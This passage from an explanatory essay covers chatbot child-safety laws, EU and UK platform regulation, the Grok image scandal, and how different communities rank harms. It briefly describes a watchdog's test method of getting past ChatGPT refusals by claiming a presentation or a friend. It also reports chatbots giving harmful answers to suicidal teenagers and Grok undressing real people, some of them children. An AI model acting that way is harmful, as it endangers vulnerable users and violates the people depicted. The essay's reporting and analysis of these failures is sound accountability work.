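Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

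The duties to minors apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. The referral counts will be as hard to interpret as companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, because better detection raises both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that it is unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT shows how homework help from such a chatbot can turn into a relationship.

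Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One required regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another required reasonable steps against manipulating users' emotions to keep them engaged, according to the Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The final text contains neither requirement. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support over what it called "industry-friendly exemptions" (ArcaMax), and its founder, James Steyer, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*). The industry group TechNet still opposed the bill (ArcaMax).

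Common Sense had sponsored a different bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Violations could have cost $25,000 each. Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, fearing that it might amount to a ban. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told Axios that it would still have allowed educational tools (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

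Newsom's reading seems partly right, because no chatbot maker could honestly promise that its model would never give a suicidal teenager a harmful answer. Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 found some inappropriate responses in long conversations about suicide, even with the app's instructions. A company worried about $25,000 fines might well have shut teenagers out. Whether that would have been bad for them is a separate question. Character.AI did much the same thing voluntarily within weeks.

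### Adam's Law

After the veto, Common Sense and OpenAI each proposed a California ballot measure. In January 2026 they merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages and banned both simulated romance with children and advertising aimed at them (Common Sense Media, 2026). The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED noted in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

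Meanwhile, legislators drafted SB 1119. In April, when most of the industry opposed the bill, Maria Raine went to Sacramento to support it. By the end of August, OpenAI (2026) had written to Newsom in strong support. Gizmodo said it was unclear whether Sam Altman had played any part in changing the text. Newsom signed the bill, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September.

Under California's new chatbot law, companies' main duties are to limit how long minors can chat, prepare safety plans and alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law also closes SB 243's loophole about knowing a user's age. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

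OpenAI may have supported the bill because it had less to change than some competitors, having already launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, and because it preferred this bill to something like AB 1064. It may also have concluded that the protections were right. Campaigners got a law with several duties that SB 243 lacked, less than a year after losing on AB 1064.

Congress has moved more slowly. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act, introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April 2026, would give parents control over time limits and privacy settings. At the end of November 2026, no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants a legal duty of care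 that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and publish their test results. It argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary protections that become inconvenient.

### What the groups do

Bereaved parents have become some of the most effective campaigners. They can describe a death to a committee in a way no researcher can, and as plaintiffs they can demand companies' internal documents. By October 2025, more than 150 families who had lost children to harms from social media and AI were calling for safer chatbots, according to a press release from the California State Assembly (*OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Their cases are evidence of terrible harm, though they don't show how common it is.

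Common Sense Media became known for telling parents which films and apps suit their children. It now rates chatbots, surveys teenagers and sponsors bills, so it often cites its own research to support its own legislation. When AB 1064 passed the state senate, for example, the group said that three in four teenagers "use" AI companions. Its 2025 survey had found that 72% had tried one at least once and about half used them regularly, so the word "use" made the habit sound more common than the survey had found.

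The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whose chief executive the US government tried to deport, mostly tests platforms and publicises the failures.

Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation work on child sexual abuse material and rely more on cooperation with companies. Thorn builds and sells detection software, including the classifier that OpenAI uses, and researches how offenders approach children. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline whose analysts examine reported pages, get illegal images removed, and give companies lists of hashes and web addresses to block. Technology companies help fund it through membership fees. Both groups need companies to adopt their tools, which gives them more influence over engineers than CCDH has and more reason to avoid public fights with companies.

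Their numbers should be read with the same caution as those from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, because they can also rise when people search more. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026) repeats an Internet Watch Foundation figure of more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14% from a year earlier.

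### How a test study works

CCDH's *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, is typical. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. The group then sent each of 60 such prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's API, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

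Repeating each prompt is useful because a chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. But the 1,200 answers cover only 60 prompts, which the researchers chose to look for harmful answers. A different set might have produced harmful answers 20% or 80% of the time. People can also disagree about what counts as harmful, for instance when an answer gives a crisis line and then some of the information the user asked for.

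The 53% figure also doesn't measure how often real teenagers get such answers, because that depends on how often they ask. Suppose teenagers have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a week. If one in 1,000 contains a prompt like CCDH's, that is 10,000 conversations, and a 53% rate would mean 5,300 harmful answers. If one in 100,000 does, the same rate would mean 53.

This kind of test may also miss the worst failures, because most test prompts are short. Shortly after the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A researcher posing as an unhappy user for a few hours can't easily reproduce a real teenager's months of reliance on a chatbot.

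Test studies are good evidence on the narrower question of whether a chatbot behaves as its company says. If a company says its chatbot refuses to help a 13-year-old with a dangerous diet, one recorded answer giving that help disproves the claim, and others can repeat the test after the company says it has fixed the problem. Common Sense tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and rated it an "unacceptable risk" because the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

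Researchers can estimate how common harmful output is when they can sample what people made. In January 2026 CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images from Grok, the chatbot built into X, after users had been asking it to undress women in photographs. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH could take this sample because Grok, unlike ChatGPT, posted its output publicly.

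### Partners and opponents

Common Sense gave its low rating nine months after announcing a joint ballot measure with OpenAI, so the partnership evidently did not silence it. Partnerships can still shape what a group asks for. OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint of April 2026, a set of proposals against AI-enabled sexual exploitation, drew on advice from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and an association of attorneys general. It calls for state laws that clearly cover AI-made abuse material and for more detailed reports from companies. These requests are sensible, but they mostly concern criminals who misuse AI, whereas a family suing OpenAI over its chatbot's own words would want the law to address harm from the product itself.

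In 2023 CCDH published reports saying that hate speech was flourishing on X, and the company sued. X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by using software to collect posts, and had improperly gained access to data through another organisation's account. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

X had publicly called the research misleading, and CCDH's choice of samples was open to criticism. But X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports contained false statements. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed. A small group must spend money and staff time defending itself even against a suit that fails, and other groups may have decided to study companies less likely to sue.

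### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of his classmates into nude pictures and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls was Elliston Berry, then 14. Her mother spent months trying to get the pictures removed. Snapchat took them down after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and Berry and other victims campaigned for it. Melania Trump began supporting it in 2025. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. No chatbot bill has passed so easily, probably because hardly anyone defends publishing fake nude images of schoolgirls.

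The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' posts had a year to set up a removal process. A victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

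Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation support helping victims but objected to this process. Platforms risk a penalty if they ignore a valid request, but are protected from liability if they delete a lawful picture in good faith. A platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to decide is therefore safer deleting. American copyright law lets the person who posted something contest its removal and penalises people who knowingly make false claims, but the Act does neither. Somebody could use it to remove a news photograph or legal pornography, and Trump told Congress that he intended to use it for himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse and wanted the criminal law, also opposed the removal rules because it feared the government would enforce them selectively.

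The objection is serious, but Congress could address it with two modest changes, an appeal and a penalty for dishonest requests. It could still keep the deadline, which matters because a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon.

Prosecutors could use the criminal provisions immediately, and an Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 in the first known conviction. The FTC could enforce the 48-hour rule only from 19 May 2026, too late for the women whom Grok's users had digitally undressed in images that January. The Act punishes publishing such images but not offering a tool that makes them. To judge the removal rule, outsiders would need to know how many requests platforms received, how many they refused and how many of the removed pictures were lawful.

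### The case against many of the bills

By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) accepts that suicides and shootings show a need for regulation. But she argues that many of the bills copy ideas already failing on social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans.

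Age checks are the most awkward case because a company has to check adults to find the children, and it may ask for an identity document or a face scan from people who came to discuss an illness or a divorce. Ambrose would instead have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. The device would pass this on to websites and apps, so nobody would have to hand over extra personal data. Her plan is better for privacy, but it protects only children whose parents mark the device and who don't borrow another one. Adam's Law lets companies avoid checking everyone by treating all users as minors, though adults may not put up with it.

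Bans have different drawbacks. Opponents of AB 1064 said that it could deprive children of AI tutors and of programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, according to Newsday. A teenager barred from ChatGPT may also move to an obscure app with no safety team. Americans for Responsible Innovation shares that last concern, and concludes that the law should impose duties on every company instead of relying on the biggest to behave well.

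Ambrose also advises against legal time limits, warning labels and what she calls scapegoating sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree). She prefers to let parents set limits. Her argument is stronger on time limits, which don't distinguish between a child studying algebra and one in despair, than on sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal boy's reasoning is dangerous however long he uses it, and few parents could find a setting to prevent that. She does want specific rules for conversations in which children mention suicide, also the focus of the Raines' campaign.

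## What regulators require of platforms and chatbots

California's chatbot laws list particular duties, such as reminding children to take a break. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves much more to the company, requiring the largest online services to work out what harm they might cause, reduce it and let outsiders check the results. Britain's Online Safety Act relies on a similar process for a narrower range of harms. EU lawmakers adopted the DSA in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared, and regulators are still deciding how to apply it to chatbots.

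### The DSA's annual cycle

A service qualifies for the DSA's strictest tier when it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then designates it as a "very large" online platform or search engine, and the company has four months to prepare for the extra duties. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, according to PPC Land, and the total had reached 28 by the end of August 2026.

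Each year the company must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes these as a long list of "broad and ambiguous topics", including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, "civic discourse", public health and the safety of minors. Before launch, the company must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

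An independent auditor reviews the company's compliance every year, but the company chooses the auditor. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data, and other researchers have a right to data that is already public on the service. Nineteen services published the first risk assessments and audits in late November 2024, according to Sullivan (2025).

Companies must also report on their content moderation twice a year. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined reports from the EU's eight largest social media platforms after the Commission standardised the format, and found that compliance and data quality still varied.

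Reports that follow a common format can still mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings to users as suspensions, so someone who read only the spreadsheet could easily think OpenAI had suspended far more people than it had. The company also counts removing a piece of content and closing the account as two actions. It files each complaint under the category the complainant chose, even when staff found a different violation.

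### Investigations and fines

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, demand information, carry out inspections and impose temporary measures. It can also accept a company's commitments to fix the problem. Otherwise, it usually publishes preliminary findings, the company reads the file and replies, and the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

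The Commission can press a company to change its product as well as its reports. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless feed could put users into "autopilot mode", and suggested that the company redesign the app. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for 2025 sales of up to $186 billion. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion. In November the Commission also made a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

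Actual fines have been much smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. It approved the company's plan for complying with the DSA the following July (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. The European Commission designated it as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". OpenAI already had to meet the general duties for search engines, and the strictest tier's additional duties apply from January 2027.

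ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people know ChatGPT as a chatbot, and that it doesn't always search the web during a conversation. It may run a search when a teenager asks for a crisis line's number but not when a teenager spends three hours explaining why life is hopeless, and families are suing OpenAI over conversations of the second kind.

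Commentators disagree about whether the designation covers conversations like the teenager's. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The Commission said in its announcement that it can examine related systems "where applicable", which doesn't settle the question. OpenAI could cite Snapchat as a precedent for a narrow reading, since the Commission designated its social network but not its private messages.

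Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT has features of a platform as well as a search engine, because it stores users' uploads and the custom chatbots they build. They want OpenAI to assess the risks of both functions. The Next Web warns that calling ChatGPT a platform would give OpenAI liability protection meant for companies that host other people's content, even though OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers.

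Some of the new duties are hard to apply to chatbots. A company that recommends content must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) suggests in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that switching off ChatGPT's memory might satisfy this rule, but the chatbot would still use everything the person had said in the current conversation. If a woman mentions her job, her town and her chest pains, all three may affect which sources ChatGPT chooses. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot would be almost useless if it ignored what the user had just said.

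Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. The DSA requires a public archive showing how a company aimed each advertisement at particular groups of people. OpenAI might argue that the hints describe conversations rather than people, but a hint such as "newly diagnosed with diabetes" would describe both. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines requiring OpenAI to publish the hints.

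The duty to assess important new features before launch may be the hardest to apply, because AI companies update their models so often. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* that OpenAI has little guidance to follow. OpenAI could spend much of its time writing assessments if the Commission treats every update as critical. But if almost no updates count as critical, a change that made ChatGPT more flattering might reach millions of people before anyone had to consider the risk.

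### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with one another. Since March 2025 companies have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. Since July 2025 they have also had to protect children from harmful material, including by using highly effective age checks for pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties.

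The Act does not apply at all to a chatbot that meets three conditions, which Ofcom (2026) explained in February. The chatbot must let users interact only with it and not with each other, must not search multiple websites or databases, and must be unable to generate pornography. A companion app that only chats in private could meet all three. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, many of the chatbot's answers can fall outside it.

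| | DSA's strictest tier | Online Safety Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of service | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Small services as well as large ones |
| Main concern | Systemic risks, some of which involve lawful content | Illegal content and harm to children |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Private chat with no web search | Disputed for ChatGPT | Outside the Act, unless the chatbot can produce pornography |

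The Secretary of State for technology told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. Ofcom said it was supporting that work but that any new powers were for the government and Parliament to decide.

Ofcom has had trouble collecting the fines it imposes. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, totalling more than £7 million, but only two of the companies had paid, for a total of £135,000. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explains that most of the early cases involved small overseas services, from which it is hard to collect money. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

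In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or advertising, or to have internet providers block it. It can't do this just because a company hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggested changing that rule and letting Ofcom order urgent temporary action without going to court, a power that would have been useful during the Grok scandal.

### The Grok investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images, some of which showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. DW says, more cautiously, that tens of thousands of the images "appear to depict children".

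The Commission had already asked X about Grok the previous September, after the chatbot produced antisemitic content, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

Ofcom contacted X about the images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to prevent Grok's account from making intimate images of people. The Commission opened its own case on 26 January and is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and sent the Commission a special report on them before launch (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

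On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's standalone service, which xAI ran. The Act applied when Grok posted a picture on X, because other users could see it, but generally did not apply when someone made the same picture privately in the standalone service. If the picture was pornographic, the Act would require age checks, but these do not protect the woman shown in it. From 6 February, making or requesting such an image was a crime.

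Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned to supplement X's own account of the problem with a "behavioural audit" in February and March, in which Ofcom researchers would test X and Grok using the regulator's own accounts and devices.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X. The problem was not directly related to the Grok scandal, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom therefore set aside X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them, and concentrated on illegal content. Before it can fine X, Ofcom has to issue provisional findings and let the company respond.

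By early December 2026, neither regulator had announced a penalty over the images. The investigations may have hurried X into changing Grok, though X also faced an international outcry. The changes were evidently incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the people had not consented.

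In September Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the DSA. One practical advantage of a ban is that regulators can object to a tool without first showing that the company's risk assessment was inadequate.

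### Whether paperwork is replacing safety

Casey Newton worried that trust and safety was becoming a compliance department. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, Citron and Waldman (2026) make a similar argument in detail. They argue that the field is changing rather than collapsing, as paperwork replaces broader efforts to make online spaces healthy. They draw on Citron's years of advising technology companies about online abuse and on Waldman's field research into how such companies turn laws into routines.

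In the podcast *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), law professors Citron and Waldman described how companies put a law into practice. A lawyer turns the law into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a plan, and an engineer builds what the plan requires. Waldman compares this to a game of telephone, in which the message changes each time someone passes it on. A duty to protect children's well-being might reach the engineer as an instruction to add a warning screen. Safety also becomes one department's job. By contrast, Citron says that before Elon Musk bought Twitter, its product staff shared the safety work because the company's leaders supported it.

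Citron and Waldman also point to the growing number of vendors that sell compliance services. They say compliance staff look for ways to satisfy the law, which can lead to "creative lawyering and avoidance". Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* notes that outside firms already supplied moderation and its tools, and have recently begun to help with new regulations.

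The Commission's case against Meta is good evidence for this argument, if the preliminary findings hold up. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four annual assessments it completed for Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU, and Meta failed to put in place measures to detect the fake accounts posting them in bulk. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and took until December 2026 to reach preliminary findings.

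In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours (Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*). X had met the agreed speed targets by October, but reviewers can meet such targets while making wrong decisions, and Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts.

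But the argument depends on companies having once done better without such laws, and Citron's own stories suggest that they were unreliable even then. She says companies put far more money into moderation from around 2014 because advertisers objected to appearing beside rape threats. Google was the hardest company to persuade to act on intimate images published without consent. At Facebook, a research team found that explaining the rules to users who broke them reduced bad behaviour, but management said doing so was too expensive.

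Trust and safety grew partly out of older legal duties, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association, so legal compliance is not new to the field. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) attributes the recent spread of AI spam, fake nudes and violent hate speech to companies' lack of concern, not to a culture of compliance. He credits many of the field's achievements to public pressure and the threat of regulation.

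Legal duties may also protect teams that executives would otherwise cut. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who joined Citron and Waldman on the podcast, says staff often warn about a problem for a year and are ignored until it causes bad publicity. A law gives them something to cite before then. Griffiths told the Lords committee that large penalties get safety noticed in "the executive suites". Allen is chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people in the field. In a survey from about 2024, 84% of the members who responded wanted more regulation of social media. They are unlikely to be typical of the industry, and Allen stresses that the type of regulation matters.

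This evidence doesn't prove that the laws have saved jobs. A good test would compare staffing at similar companies with and without such duties. Allen says he has little data even on whether the recent layoffs hit trust and safety especially hard, but he thinks they hit the Meta researchers who asked users about their bad experiences hard. If he is right, a company could keep the staff who write its risk assessment but lose the researchers who know what it should cover. That would support Citron and Waldman's concern even if the law had protected the compliance team.

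Regulators can make companies' paperwork harder to fake by running their own tests, as Ofcom planned to do with Grok. They can also ask about specific harms, which makes it harder for a company to avoid discussing them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can do this through transparency notices, and has used one to question Roblox about grooming, sexual predators, cyberbullying and online hate.

### The danger to lawful speech

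Some critics fear instead that companies will delete too much in order to comply with these laws. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key systemic risks, but much disinformation is legal. As with the Take It Down Act's removal rule, a company that fears a fine is safer deleting a false but lawful claim about an election than leaving it up.

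Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, argues that American courts have rightly struck down laws that let the government set new rules for online speech. European law allows more restrictions, but officials there can abuse a vague power too. Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, think the DSA could improve respect for rights but warn that it is prone to misuse as it stands. Thierry Breton's 2024 letter to Musk shows that a commissioner can publicly threaten a platform before anyone has found a breach.

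The DSA's safeguards require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, including free expression, and let users challenge moderation decisions through the company's complaints system or an outside dispute body. Griffin (2025), in *Procedural fetishism in the Digital Services Act*, doubts that this approach is enough. She argues that platforms disproportionately censor marginalised users while also failing to protect them from hate speech and harassment.

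A law that covers something as vague as "civic discourse" does endanger lawful speech. But that danger is a weak reason not to act against Grok, since people can argue about politics without using AI to undress strangers in photographs. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with more contested material if they can't enforce the law in a case involving child sexual abuse images. Enforcement in such cases also poses the least risk to political speech.

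## How each community decides which harms come first

A regulator whose staff spend a year investigating Grok has fewer people to investigate scams. Trust and safety teams, accountability researchers and existential-risk researchers face similar choices. They rank harms so differently that they could disagree about what to do first even if they agreed on every fact.

### How bad, how common and how fixable

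Trust and safety teams usually start by asking how severe a harm is and how likely it is. TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design* also considers how many people a harm affects and how often it recurs, and notes that the most common abuse, such as spam, is not the most severe. On a running service, a team can estimate prevalence, the share of activity that is harmful, by checking a random sample. Suppose one message in 100 is spam and one in 10 million comes from an adult grooming a child. Spam is 100,000 times as prevalent, but grooming is so much more severe that no sensible manager would divide staff in that proportion.

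Judging severity is difficult too. Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) divide harm into physical, emotional, relational and financial types and list eight factors that affect its severity, including intent, urgency and vulnerability. For example, a $500 theft might annoy one user but leave another unable to pay the rent.

Teams also consider what they can enforce. TSPA says they weigh the likely effect of a remedy against the staff and effort it needs. A team might therefore change a risky default setting before tackling a more serious problem it can't detect. This gets quick results, but hidden abuse can remain a low priority for years. It is also hard to get funding to address harms that nobody can count. Stamos (2026), in the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, says many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" and that teams use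 measurements to argue for investment.

AI companies use similar lists. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) names factors such as likelihood, scale, duration, the people affected and how feasible a remedy is. The company handles catastrophic risks separately, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This separation makes it easier to avoid the awkward question of how much fraud would have to be prevented to justify a slightly higher chance of a biological attack.

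### Who is harmed and who can object

Accountability researchers prioritise harms by asking who bears them, who has power over the system that caused them, and whether the people harmed can get redress. The total number of people harmed matters less to them. For example, they saw the errors reported in *Gender Shades* as urgent because those errors fell so heavily on darker-skinned women.

*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) summarises Shelby and colleagues' classification of harms, several of which can occur without any user breaking a rule. These include representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group; allocative harms, such as unfairly refusing someone a loan; and quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some people.

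Suppose one faulty program gives a million people poor film recommendations, and another wrongly stops welfare payments to 500 families who have no way to appeal. An accountability researcher would start with the families. They are worse off and can't switch to another welfare agency, and the agency faces few consequences if it ignores them.

This method reveals injustices that an average hides. It works less well when several powerless groups need help at once, or when a remedy for one group would make a useful service slightly worse for everyone else, because researchers still have to compare amounts of harm in those cases.

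### Probability, stakes and what an effort changes

Many existential-risk researchers compare expected value, which means multiplying each possible result by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. For an effort to prevent extinction, the sum is:

$$\text{expected lives saved} = P \times r \times N$$

- *P* is the chance of extinction without the effort.
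- *r* is the share of that chance that the effort removes.
- *N* is the number of lives that extinction would cost.

A funder might have to choose between two programmes. One would certainly prevent 1,000 serious injuries. The other would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. With 8 billion people alive today, that cut would save 8,000 lives on average, so the extinction programme is easily the better choice by expected value.

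But the result depends on the one-in-a-million figure. The table shows how the result changes as that figure varies, first counting only people alive today and then counting 100 trillion future people.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives, people alive today | Expected lives, 100 trillion future people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 100 million |
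| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 100 |

If a grave injury counts as much as a death, and only people alive today matter, the injury programme does more good whenever the reduction in extinction risk is smaller than one in 8 million. If ten injuries count as one death, the threshold falls to one in 80 million. Counting future people as well lowers the one-in-8-million threshold to one in 100 billion.

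Nobody can measure whether a programme cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, because that would require comparing many worlds with the programme to many without it. The "certain" 1,000 injuries are also a simplification because, as TSPA points out, measuring prevention means estimating what would have happened otherwise. But a platform can make that estimate by showing a new warning to half its users and comparing the two halves.

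### The longtermist argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only extinction would prevent all later human history.

Bostrom (2013) calculates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> (10 million billion) future lives of normal length. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. Under these assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. As a rule of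 thumb, he suggests that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They answer the objection that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict by pointing to conditions that, once reached, last for a very long time. Extinction is permanent, and a superintelligence that took control might keep it for as long as civilisation lasted. Anyone who can change the odds of entering such a condition can therefore affect the far future without predicting its details.

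They compare spending on AI safety with buying bed nets against malaria, which saves about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective AI safety work is, so they use guesses they consider cautious. The table shows these guesses alongside much more sceptical figures that they also discuss.

| | Cautious guesses | Sceptical guesses |
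| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected future people | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Share of that chance that $1 billion removes | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expected lives saved per $100 | 100 | 0.001 |

Spending on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as the same spending on bed nets under the cautious guesses, but only a twenty-fifth as much under the sceptical ones. Greaves and MacAskill call the sceptical combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. They think an estimate of 100 trillion future people is far too low, and their main estimate is ten billion times higher. It is so high because it is an average that allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs, and even a tiny chance of a gigantic future population accounts for most of such an average.

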